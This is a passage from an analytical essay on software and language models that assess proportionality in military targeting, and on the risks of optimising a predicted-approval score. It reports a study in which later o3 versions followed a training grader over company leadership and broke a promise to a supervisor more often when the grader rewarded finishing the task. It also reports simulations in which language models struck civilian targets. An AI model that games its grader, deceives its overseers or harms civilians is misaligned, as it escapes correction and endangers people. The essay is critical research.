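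The Pentagon reports that in an Army exercise this work cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 per cent. Shoker and Dorsey (2026) reply in *Testing the Limits* that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. If the occupancy data for the apartment block leave out a family in the basement, a faster check may still miss them.

### A ratio and a threshold

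To assess proportionality, a program also needs a value for military advantage and a way to compare it with the harm. In *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law*, Zurek, Woodcock and colleagues (2022) present a weighting model that makes this comparison for military decision support systems. They also ask whether users could understand the model's answers and how the model fits the reasonable commander standard.

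Two members of that team, Tomasz Zurek and Tom van Engers, worked with the lawyer Jonathan Kwik on a related design that reduces the comparison to one line. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, treat an attack as legal if

IH / MA ≤ p

Here IH is the incidental harm, MA is the military advantage and p is the highest acceptable ratio between them.

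Suppose the commander's staff measure harm in expected deaths and give the command post 4 points on a ten-point scale of military advantage. The ratio is

6 / 4 = 1.5

The program labels the strike legal with p set at 2 and illegal with p set at 1. If an officer valued the command post at only 2.5 points, the ratio would be 2.4, and the program would label the strike illegal even with p at 2.

The threshold p, a number of deaths per point of military advantage, is the coefficient that Sulitzeanu-Kenan and his colleagues had hoped experts would supply. Someone still has to choose its value before running the program, which then applies that person's view to every attack.

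Using a single ratio also means assuming that acceptable harm rises in direct proportion to the advantage. If p is 2, a target worth 1 point justifies two deaths and a target worth 10 points justifies twenty, but nobody has shown that reviewers reason this way. The average hides the range of outcomes. Two deaths would give a ratio of 0.5 and fifteen would give 3.75, but the program uses only the average, so it approves the strike even though a collapse would far exceed its threshold.

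Kwik and colleagues apply the same quantities to the rules on precautions. If several weapons could be used against the target, their program selects the one with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. A smaller bomb that kills one person and achieves 3 points of advantage has a ratio of 0.33, so the program would select it over the larger bomb.

Their formula for choosing between two targets mistranslates the treaty's rule into code. The treaty requires attackers to choose the less harmful target when both offer a similar advantage. The formula selects the first target if the advantages are similar and attacking the first would cause less harm. Otherwise it selects the second, even when the advantages are not similar, and however many civilians the attack would kill. Programmers could easily correct this error, but someone would have to compare the formula with the treaty to find it.

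Kwik and colleagues propose a hypothetical design that combines data-driven methods, which can cope with a changing battlefield, with written rules that people can inspect. They do not claim that engineers could build every part of it. The harm and the advantage, which are the hardest inputs, would still have to come from another source.

### Rules with blurred edges

Clara Maathuis, a researcher at the Open University of the Netherlands, has worked on many of the other systems. *Decision support model for effects estimation and proportionality assessment* describes one that assesses cyber operations. Its designers studied real and simulated operations and held interviews and focus groups with technical and military experts. Four such experts then evaluated the system in a focus group, using two cases.

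This is a way of learning from experts, but two cases are too few to estimate how often the model would match their opinion.

*Modelling the Influential Factors Embedded in the Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Chockalingam, 2023) uses a Bayesian belief network, which links factors by the probability that one affects another. The network covers military, technical and social or ethical factors. It can help planners see what goes into a decision, but it does not determine how many deaths are too many.

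A later model, described in Maathuis and Scharringa's *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, uses *fuzzy logic*, which allows a number to belong partly to several categories. Six deaths might count as 0.7 "medium" and 0.3 "high", which avoids a sharp line between the two at, say, seven. The model takes four inputs: civilian injuries, civilian deaths, damage to civilian objects and military advantage. One of its rules labels an attack "high disproportional" if injuries are low, deaths are high, civilian objects are damaged and the military advantage is very low.

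A neural network then adjusts the categories and the conclusions of the rules to fit a set of examples, which makes the model *neuro-fuzzy*. Suppose two rules apply to the apartment block. One concludes "disproportionate", which counts as 1, and fits the case to a degree of 0.3. The other concludes "proportionate", which counts as 0, and fits to a degree of 0.6. The program weights each conclusion by its share of the total fit:

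(0.3 / 0.9) × 1 + (0.6 / 0.9) × 0 ≈ 0.33

The score of 0.33 is below the cut-off of 0.5, so the answer is "proportionate". The score measures only how well the case fits the rules, not the probability that a tribunal would condemn such a strike.

Maathuis and Scharringa tested four versions of a model. With two possible answers, the model was 72 per cent accurate when it left out psychological harm and 64 per cent accurate when it included it. With four possible answers, from "proportional" to "very high disproportional", it was 61 per cent accurate without psychological harm and 68 per cent accurate with it. They conclude that either a simple or a more advanced approach works better than something in between. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, since they do not report how many examples they used. They also do not report who labelled the examples, so it is unclear whose judgments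 the model was matching.

### Learning by reward

In 2026 Maathuis turned to *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out answers and receives rewards or penalties. Maathuis, in *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, kept the same four inputs but reduced them to broad categories. Injuries, deaths and military advantage can each be low, medium or high, and damage to civilian objects is either present or absent. This gives

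3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54

possible situations. The apartment block might be medium, medium, medium and "yes". Somebody has to decide that six deaths count as medium before the program sees the case, and that decision contains much of the judgment.

In each round the program receives one of the 54 situations at random and answers "proportional" or "disproportional". It gains 10 points if the answer matches what Maathuis calls the expert rule and loses 10 if it does not. For each situation, the program keeps a running value for both answers, which the standard Q-learning formula updates:

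new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next situation − old value)

The learning rate α sets how much the program changes after each answer, and γ sets how much future rewards count. In the version without psychological harm, α was 0.1 and γ was 0.9. All values start at zero, so the first correct answer raises its value to 0.1 × 10 = 1, and a first wrong answer lowers its value to −1. The program gradually learns to choose the rewarded answer in every situation.

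Q-learning is designed for tasks such as driving or playing a game, where each action affects what happens next. Here the next situation is drawn at random regardless of the program's answer, so the program has no later effects to plan for and only has to memorize 54 answers.

The program scored 100 per cent on all 54 situations in the scheme, but Maathuis had trained it on those same situations. A lookup table would have scored the same. The result shows that the program can store a rule but gives no evidence about whether the rule is right.

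Lawyers disagree about whether psychological harm counts in a proportionality assessment. The designer settled the question by changing the rule to include it, which raised the number of "disproportional" situations from 20 to 22. The program scored 100 per cent under both versions of the rule.

*Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models*, a companion paper by Maathuis, tests two other learning methods on the same 54 situations. SARSA resembles Q-learning but updates its values using the answer the program actually gives next. PPO adjusts the probability of each answer in small steps. The first row of the table shows the score a program would get by calling every attack proportional.

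| Method | Accuracy without psychological harm | Accuracy with psychological harm |
|---|---|---|
| Always "proportional" | 63% | 59% |
| Q-learning | 100% | 100% |
| SARSA | about 44% | about 41% |
| PPO | 100% | 100% |

SARSA did worse than a program that ignores its inputs. Maathuis attributes this to too little exploration and a bias in the way SARSA updates its values. However, the reported rewards do not fit the reported accuracy. A program that is right 44 per cent of the time would earn an average of

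0.44 × 10 − 0.56 × 10 = −1.2

points per answer, so its total reward should be negative. The paper reports a stable total of about +48 per training episode. The program may have learned the rule reasonably well, with the error arising in the test.

If the neuro-fuzzy model's examples had the same mix of answers as those behind the first row, its two-answer versions beat always answering "proportional" by about nine and five percentage points.

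Maathuis acknowledges that the models may be overfitted, meaning too closely tied to their training cases, and suggests adding other variables and data. Maathuis (2026) also built a model inspired by the immune system, which again uses injuries, deaths, object damage and military advantage as inputs. Changing the learning method cannot improve these models much as long as the right answers come from a rule the designers supply.

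### Language models in a simulated war

Language models can read a plain-language description of an attack without someone first sorting it into 54 categories. Drinkall tested how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 choose targets. Newer models have since overtaken all three. He ran 90 simulated crises, 30 with each model. In each crisis, six copies of one model played six fictional countries for 14 turns. Each country could choose three actions per turn from a list of 30, including diplomatic messages, cyber operations and strikes.

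Five of the strikes hit purely civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Another five hit *dual-use* targets, which serve both civilians and armed forces, such as bridges and power stations. Drinkall gave each of these ten strikes a simulated casualty value, based on the average number of civilian deaths in three real attacks of the same kind. The value is 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital.

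LLaMA attacked at least one purely civilian target in 66.7 per cent of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in 16.7 per cent. Across all three models, the average casualty value of strikes on civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The choice of model mattered more than whether the crisis took place in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

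The models avoided civilian targets to some extent. Six countries choosing three actions over 14 turns make up to 252 choices, so random selection would produce up to 42 strikes on civilian targets per run. LLaMA averaged 3.47 and Gemini 0.90. Even so, a model that occasionally proposes bombing a refugee camp would be unsuitable for military planning.

The benchmark tests distinction much more than proportionality, because strikes on purely civilian targets are unlawful without any weighing. Proportionality matters for the dual-use strikes, but the benchmark assigns no value to their military advantage, so it cannot show whether the 30 deaths at a railway station would be excessive. Drinkall treats dual-use strikes as a legal "grey zone" and presents the casualty values only as a way to compare models, since they ignore factors such as warnings and the time of day.

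### Language models and legal experts

Other tests measure whether models recognise illegal requests. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight language models prompts that explicitly violated IHL. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) puts the number of prompts at 322, including requests for advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of them, and the best refused more than 98 per cent. These cases are easy, like flattening a village because of one sniper, so the results reveal little about how a model would judge harder cases such as the apartment block.

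*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses harder problems. It asks nine language models to recommend a course of action in 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. The scenarios include human shields, protected sites and civilians close to military targets.

Three experts in military law wrote checklists for marking the answers. The proportionality checklist compares the expected military advantage with the anticipated civilian harm, using past cases as a guide. Three language models then used the checklists to judge the answers, settling legal questions by majority vote.

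Claude Opus 4.6 made a legally compliant recommendation 92.0 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 per cent. Three small models that can run on a laptop did so between 31.0 and 38.5 per cent of the time. Disproportionate force was the most common type of violation, at 38 per cent of the total. Reasoning at length before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the five models that could do it.

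The ranking should be treated with some caution because all three judges were also contestants and marked their own answers. Li and colleagues ran the tests in January and February 2026, so newer models may score higher.

A model's refusal rate was a poor indicator of how well it knew the law. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of the scenarios, more than twice as many as Claude Opus 4.6, but complied with the law less often. The three leading commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet region, although Li and colleagues considered the violence similar. A commander who took refusals as legal warnings would therefore sometimes be misled, because the name of a region, or details that suggest it, can trigger a refusal.

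A smaller test of the judges gives the most useful result for predicting approval. Li and colleagues had five language models decide whether the recommendations in 27 scenarios broke the law, and compared their answers with the consensus of human experts. With the checklists, the models matched the experts 88.9 per cent of the time on average. When they had to assess legality without the checklists, agreement fell to 71.1 per cent. They also classed 20.0 per cent of the lawful recommendations as unlawful, compared with 6.2 per cent with the checklists.

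The gap is about five scenarios out of 27, and the reported error rates imply that 13 of the recommendations were lawful. A judge that always answered "violation" would have been right about the other 14, or 52 per cent. The models' own judgments were right more often than that, but still wrong in more than a quarter of the scenarios.

The checklists probably helped because the experts had already decided which facts matter and how to compare harm with advantage, so the models only had to apply their instructions. The test combines proportionality with other rules, so accuracy on proportionality alone could be higher or lower. The experts' answers appear only as a consensus, so nobody can use them to estimate the agreement ceiling.

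*WARBENCH* comes closer than the other systems to using the findings of reviewing bodies, because past cases helped shape its scenarios and checklists. But it still scores models on whether they match the experts' checklist. If a court acquitted the commander in the original case but the experts would have condemned the attack, a model scores higher for condemning it.

A model's test score, even a perfect one, does not measure how well people will use it. Shoker and Dorsey report that the US military used language models to identify and prioritise targets in Iran. AI companies do not test models on IHL or military decision support when deciding whether they are safe enough to sell. Shoker and Dorsey want armies to test models under the conditions in which they are used, including the operators, the command structure and the time available. Some Israeli soldiers reportedly had 20 seconds to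 validate a target. A model that is right nine times in ten on a written test may be much less safe when operators have no time to catch its errors.

### Do the numbers displace judgment?

Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, objects to the trend of expressing legal judgments as numbers. Her policy note for the Dutch think tank HCSS, *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), describes how "quantification logics" turn complex legal and ethical judgments into thresholds and statistical models. She expects this to weaken concern for civilians. In *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting*, she traces this practice to the Vietnam War and argues that relying too heavily on such models could make civilian harm seem normal.

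A score can go out of date when the target's value changes, just as it can when wedding guests arrive at the apartment block. If a ceasefire will probably begin at dawn, stopping the rocket teams is worth much less, but the program will keep using 4 points until someone changes the figure. Officers who have learned to look for a ratio below 2 may not check whether the figure needs changing.

Dorsey also insists commanders must take all feasible precautions before and during a proportionality assessment. None of Maathuis's 54 situations includes the option of a smaller bomb, so a busy officer might take the label "proportional" as clearance for a strike that breaks the rules on precautions.

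Taylor Woodcock, who also helped build the weighting model, raised a related concern. The Asser Institute's *Can ChatGPT solve legal dilemmas* reports Woodcock's criticism that ChatGPT asked whether a weapon system could itself comply with IHL. The duty to comply belongs to people, and Woodcock thinks the right question is whether commanders can still fulfil it when they use the system. Woodcock adds that their responsibility may shift to an earlier moment. With a ratio test, that would be when someone sets p. An official could in effect decide what "excessive" means for thousands of attacks while knowing nothing about the apartment block or its residents.

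The pace of recent campaigns makes these objections more serious. According to Shoker and Dorsey, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. If a program gave each target a proportionality score, officers would have little time to question the scores.

Supporters of explicit numbers reply that a commander's unrecorded judgment can also be careless or inconsistent. One commander may accept 1.5 expected deaths per point of military advantage and another may accept 4, and nobody will notice the difference if neither writes anything down. A lawyer can challenge recorded figures, and an investigator can compare them with those from other strikes. Deeks expected a similar benefit from making officers specify which facts drive their decisions. Drinkall argues similarly for benchmarks, which an army can use before deployment to see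 that one model is far more prone than another to endanger civilians.

Casualty cut-offs were already in use two decades ago, so removing the software would not end the use of numbers either. *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* argues further that proportionality and AI support fit together so well because both rest on cost-benefit analysis. If that is right, Dorsey's objection applies to much of current legal practice as well as to the programs.

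The argument for explicit numbers is convincing for estimates of harm, because they can be checked against later counts. If planners forecast six deaths and strikes like this one usually kill twelve, a later count can expose the error. But a score of 4 points for the military advantage of bombing a command post can't be checked this way. An auditor could check only whether the staff gave similar targets similar scores, which wouldn't show whether the scores were all too high.

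Armies could get much of the benefit without a formula if commanders recorded their estimates and reasons before each strike. At the end of the year, lawyers could compare all the strikes on command posts and ask why one commander accepted twenty expected deaths when the others accepted no more than six.

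## Using predicted approval as an objective

A commander can choose a plan for the apartment-block strike and then treat its predicted approval as advice. Alternatively, software can score many versions of the plan, with different bombs, times and angles of attack, and recommend the one with the highest predicted approval. In the second case, predicted approval is an *objective*, a quantity to maximize.

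A model can be reliable enough to advise on a finished plan and still be a poor objective to optimize. Its accuracy is measured on past strikes, which commanders planned without knowing its scores. Planners who search for high scores will find some plans that are better and others that the model overrates, and they cannot tell which are which from the score alone.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in monetary policy. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), he observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once people try to use them for control. The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this wording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

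David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law:

- *Regressional*: the measure matches the goal imperfectly, so anyone who selects on the measure also selects its errors. A basketball team that drafts players on height alone will sign some tall people who play badly.
- *Extremal*: selection goes so far that the usual link between measure and goal breaks down. The highest-scoring strike may be unlike any strike in the training data.
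- *Causal*: planners change a feature that used to accompany lawful strikes but did not make them lawful.
- *Adversarial*: people who know how the measure works take advantage of it.

The causal mechanism could easily affect a targeting model. Suppose reviewers approved night strikes more often than day strikes because staff had usually spent days planning them. A model could learn to score night strikes higher. Moving a hurried strike on the apartment block to two in the morning would then raise its score without any more planning, even though all fifteen residents would be at home.

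### The best of twenty plans

The regressional mechanism is the easiest to calculate. Suppose an army's staff draw up 20 plans, each against a different command post. Each plan has a true merit, M, meaning how clearly it complies with the proportionality rule. The model's score, S, is that merit plus an error, E:

S = M + E

Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, so S stands for the score on a scale without limits, such as the logarithm of the odds. Assume that merit and error are independent, that both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution with an average of zero, and that both have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. The variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 20 normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an expected best score of

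1.87 × 1.41 ≈ 2.64

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the merit behind a score. With both averages at zero, it is

expected merit = S × Var(M) / (Var(M) + Var(E))

Merit and error vary equally here, so the fraction is one half, and the chosen plan has an expected merit of only 1.32.

| Plans to choose from | Expected score of the top scorer | Its expected true merit | Expected merit of the truly best plan |
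|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.87 |

Choosing by score still helps in this example, since a plan picked at random would have an expected merit of zero. But the score overstates the merit of the chosen plan, and the gap widens with more plans. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the same effect in business decisions, where the option that looks best tends to turn out worse than estimated even if the estimates are unbiased overall.

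Planners who know the two variances can correct for this. In the example, they would halve every score. A well-calibrated forecast already includes the correction, so it should stay accurate when a commander chooses among unrelated strikes like those in the training data.

The correction fails if all 20 plans are versions of the same strike. The target, the building and its residents stay the same, so true merit may vary little. Small changes to the inputs still change the score. If the variance of merit among the versions is 0.1 and the variance of error is still 1, the top version scores about 1.96 above the average one. Only one-eleventh of that advantage, or 0.18, comes from merit. Planners who halved the score as before would estimate the top version's advantage in merit at 0.98.

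Optimizing a score does more damage when its errors are occasionally very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect. But if extreme values are sufficiently more common among the errors than in true merit, then among the top scorers a higher score can go with lower merit.

A missing record could make the software score a plan too highly. Suppose that one plan in 100 has a blank occupancy field, that the software treats the blank as zero residents, and that a plan with this fault always scores highest. A commander who considers only one plan has a 1 per cent chance of choosing one with the fault. If the commander picks the highest-scoring of 20 plans, the chance is 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰), and with 100 plans it is 63 per cent.

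Better forecasting can reduce the model's errors in predicting what reviewers will find, but it can't correct errors the reviewers may make in judging the strike. If they habitually underestimate the danger of a building collapsing, even a perfect forecast of their findings would lead planners towards strikes that risk a collapse.

### Three ways a score can rise

If the strike on the apartment block scores 0.6 and a planner returns with a version that scores 0.8, the commander needs to know what changed.

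| What has changed | Expected deaths | Effect on the residents |
|---|---|---|
| The attack: a smaller bomb destroys the command post | 1 instead of 6 | They are safer |
| The description: the file presents the same attack more favourably | Still 6 | None |
| The review: the same attack is less likely to face a well-informed review | Still 6 | They are no safer, and have less chance of redress |

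Only the smaller bomb brings the attack closer to what the proportionality rule requires. A simple test is whether the change would still matter if nobody reviewed the strike.

New intelligence can also make an attack easier to justify without making it less harmful, for example by showing that the command post directs twice as many rocket teams as the staff had thought. The commander has then learned something about the target, whereas if the staff raise its recorded importance without new information, they change only its description.

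A description can become more favourable without anyone lying, because many entries in a targeting file are matters of judgment. Suppose five officers independently rate the military advantage of the strike on a ten-point scale, and their honest ratings vary around 4 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the five will average about 5.2. If the staff always enter the highest rating, the ratio of expected deaths to advantage falls from 1.5 to less than 1.2.

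Predicted approval assumes that a review takes place, so the chance of a review should not affect it. But that chance can still influence the prediction through the training data. If an army labels unreviewed strikes "lawful", attacks on remote villages will receive higher predicted approval because they draw few complaints and are rarely reviewed. Software that searched for high scores would then favour such attacks, even if it was not designed to avoid scrutiny.

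How much the reviewers know can matter even when the labels are correct. A criminal court that lacks evidence has to acquit, so a model trained on its verdicts could give higher scores to attacks that leave little evidence. A reviewing body that counted missing records against the army would weaken the incentive to choose such attacks.

Economists and computer scientists study similar problems in exams and loan applications. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) analyses when a scoring rule can lead people to improve themselves instead of gaming the rule. Studying for an exam, for example, is an acceptable way to raise a score. An army could likewise welcome a scoring rule that led planners to look for smaller bombs.

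Planners may often have more incentive to change how an attack is described than to change the attack itself. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can improve, manipulate their features or do nothing, and assumes that improving takes at least as much effort as manipulating. This is plausible for targeting, since using a smaller bomb may need a different aircraft and a delay until the next night, while changing an entry in a file takes a minute.

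*Gaming Helps!* (2020) cites earlier research showing that designing incentives for real improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes what. An army would have to know which inputs make an attack less harmful and which are only correlated with approval. This is clear for the size of a bomb but much less clear for the hour of a strike, and a model trained only on past judgments does not distinguish the two kinds of input.

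### What happened when developers optimised a model of human judgment

AI developers have faced this problem since they began training language models on human preferences. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a *reward model* to predict those choices. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward model's score serves as the objective, just as the predicted approval of a court or review board would.

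In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how much of this optimisation developers could do before results got worse. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model instead of people to supply the "true" scores. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and used these to select better answers or to train a model to produce them. At first the true score rose along with the smaller model's score, but with more optimisation the true score peaked and then fell.

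For the method of generating n answers and keeping the highest scorer, the true score followed the curve

R = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the language model's usual output, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α / 2β, and further selection loses some of the gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula based on experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Independent, normal errors cannot fully explain the loss after the peak, because with such errors a higher score would always mean higher expected merit.

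The amount of data also mattered. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. International cases offer only about six findings on proportionality, though a finding on an attack is not equivalent to a choice between two answers.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. They found that it grows roughly in proportion to

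√(min{log M, K})

where M is now the number of comparisons and K is the amount of optimisation, equal to the square of Gao's d. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit. Increasing the data from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the limit by only about 41 per cent. Optimising beyond what the data can support adds nothing and risks making the results worse. Aouad and colleagues also found that the process closely resembles picking from a series of normal draws with noisy feedback, so the example of the 20 plans is a reasonable first approximation.

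In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed and slightly wrong objective tends to cause a catastrophe, whereas simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

These findings matter more for an automated planner than for a small human staff. Officers who compare three or four plans optimise little, and physical limits on aircraft and weapons narrow their choice, whereas software could score thousands of combinations of bomb, hour and wording. The AI researchers could also see when to stop because they had a true score to check against, but an army has no comparable score for "excessive" harm.

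### Models that learn to follow the grader

Besides searching for high-scoring plans, an army could train a planning system with predicted approval as its reward. The system might then learn a general habit of doing whatever it expects to score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research tested language models for this habit in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They used four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, none with safety training, from successive stages of one training run.

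Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each version of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the *grader*, the automated process that scores the model during training, preferred one style of computer code and the company's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy wrote code in the style its grader supposedly preferred, the model was following the grader over the leadership. They ran the same comparison with users and with an invented European law.

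On average across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones. The trend was strong in some tests and weak or uncertain in others. Behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

A test of honesty had more serious implications. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task.

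| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the other when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A planning system could deceive its testers in the same way. As long as the reviewers whose judgments determined its reward judged well and had all the facts, a system that optimized for predicted approval would propose the same strikes as one that limited civilian harm. The two systems would differ where reviewers were mistaken or absent, but tests scored by the same model of the reviewers would not reveal the difference.

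The result does not apply to a model trained only to predict findings, because its training does not reward it when a strike wins approval. The o3 experiments also used coding tasks and beliefs that the researchers had planted. Those experiments are relevant to planning systems that an army trains by reward, but no published system for assessing proportionality has yet used predicted approval as the reward.

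### How argument moves a machine judge

If a language model produces the score, planners may be able to raise it by arguing better. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested 20 set-ups of language models as judges on 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. Four models, three of which also served as judges, acted as advocates, writing arguments of up to 300 words for each side. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate would have won about half the time before a judge unaffected by the advocates' skill.

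Every judge favoured some advocates over others. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the result in 11 to 58 per cent of trials, and in 11 to 18 per cent for the leading commercial models of late 2025.

A judge should respond to good arguments, so some of this influence is welcome. Advocates did slightly better when they had a summary of the arguments from the real case, which suggests that legal content played a part. But the judges' view of quality differed from that of lawyers. The judges found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs. Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges on the same cases, so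 the experiment doesn't establish whether the models are easier to sway than people.

Suttle and Lillis's test of one-sided argument is closer to targeting, because in targeting a planning staff writes the file and nobody argues for the residents. Each model first decided a case without any arguments and then received an argument for the opposite result. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer in 7 to 11 per cent of trials, and one set-up of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, did so in 93 per cent. Some small models that had seemed hard to persuade when given both sides' arguments readily changed their answers when given only one side's. Suttle and Lillis suspect that these models could not tell strong arguments from weak ones and had been choosing partly at random.

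Proportionality differs from the questions in those appeals, but competent lawyers would also disagree about the apartment block case. An army could run a similar check by having several officers describe the same strike from the same facts and comparing the scores. If the score moved from 0.5 to 0.8 between descriptions, a search for high scores would largely find favorable wording.

### Commanders already think about review

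Defenders of predicted approval can reply that commanders have always considered how their actions would later be reviewed, and that the law depends on this because a threat of punishment deters only people who can anticipate it. A commander who chooses a smaller bomb for fear of an investigation keeps residents as safe as one who chooses it out of conscience.

Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, quotes Jeremy Bentham's argument that telling judges to hang thieves also tells everyone else not to steal, probably more effectively than a plain ban. Dan-Cohen separates *conduct rules*, which guide the public, from *decision rules*, which guide officials when they judge the public. He imagines a world in which each group sits in a soundproof room and hears only its own rules. In the real world, people also learn the decision rules and may adjust their conduct to them, which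 can weaken the conduct rules.

In the law of targeting, doubt about whether residents are fighters counts in their favour before a strike but in the accused's favour at a criminal trial. The presumption of civilian status is a conduct rule for attackers, while the burden of proof is a decision rule for courts that protects defendants from wrongful conviction. A model trained on verdicts learns the effects of both. A planner who used its scores as an objective would in effect treat the protection for defendants as permission to take more risks with civilians.

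Ordinary legal advice also tells commanders something about the decision rules of courts and review boards, so the difference between that advice and a predicted score is partly one of degree. But a lawyer gives reasons, so a commander can see whether the advice concerns the attack or the difficulty of proving a crime, whereas a single score combines the two.

An experiment suggests that knowing a reviewer's views precisely can also discourage thought. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their opinions on four political issues, including the death penalty. Some answered confidentially, while others expected to justify their opinions to a partner whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown.

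People who knew their partner's views shifted their own views towards their partner's. Those who did not know thought in more complex and self-critical ways if they considered the issue before taking a position. People who had already taken a position mostly looked for reasons to defend it.

Giving opinions about the death penalty is very different from making decisions in combat, and commanders have training and legal duties that the participants lacked. But if the pattern also holds for commanders, deterrence works best when they know that someone competent will examine their reasoning but can't find out in advance which answer will satisfy that person. A predicted approval score gives them something close to that answer.

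Vagueness can also be harmful, because commanders who cannot tell what reviewers will accept may reject lawful attacks or stop taking the rule seriously. Reviewing bodies can reduce this uncertainty by publishing their reasons, which would help commanders think about the next strike and give them less room to tailor a file to a score.

### Safer designs

An army could restrict forecasts to raising objections. A low score would send a plan back for another look, while a high score would not count in the plan's favor and might not appear on screen. Planners would then have no reason to push a score from 0.8 to 0.9.

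They could still revise the description until the objection disappeared. Suppose the software objects to an excessive strike 80 per cent of the time, and that each new description gives it an independent chance of missing the problem. After five descriptions, the chance that at least one has passed is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

The army would therefore need to log every query and let the first objection stand until the attack itself changed or new intelligence arrived. An officer from outside the planning staff could decide whether either had happened.

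Measuring harm separately would make this decision easier. One team would estimate deaths and damage without seeing the approval scores, and the army would later compare the team's estimates with counts of actual casualties. If a revised plan had a higher score but the same expected harm and military advantage, the commander would know that the revision had improved the plan's description or its chances in review.

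Expected harm is a better objective than predicted approval because people can check it, but it is still an estimate and Goodhart's law applies to it too. Suppose each of 20 plans would really kill six people on average, and the team's estimates have independent, normal errors with a standard deviation of two deaths. The lowest estimate will average

6 − (1.87 × 2) ≈ 2.3

A commander who picked that plan would expect about two deaths but cause six. The remedy is to have people who have not seen the first estimate make a new one for the chosen plan. If their errors are independent of the first team's, the new estimate will average six.

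Aouad and colleagues mention other safeguards that AI researchers have developed, such as deliberately pessimistic scores, combinations of several models and limits on how far optimisation may go. An army could train separate models on different reviewing bodies and use the lowest score. But the models would probably share many errors because they would have so few findings to learn from. Limiting the number of plans the software may compare is cruder but doesn't need more data.

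The army would also need reviewers whose findings never enter the training data. Lawyers from an allied army could judge a random sample of files based on what the commander knew, without seeing the scores. Suppose average predicted approval rises from 0.70 to 0.85 from one year to the next, while the outside lawyers approve 70 per cent of the files in both years. The higher scores would probably reflect the model's errors or the habits of the reviewers it learned from, rather than more careful attacks.

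The outside lawyers may accept more or fewer deaths than the army's own reviewers, so changes in their approval rate over time are more informative than the rate itself. With 100 files a year, chance alone could move that rate by about 13 percentage points either way, and detecting smaller drifts would take several hundred files. The army would also have to keep these findings out of the training data, however scarce labels are, because otherwise planners could start optimising for the outside lawyers as well.

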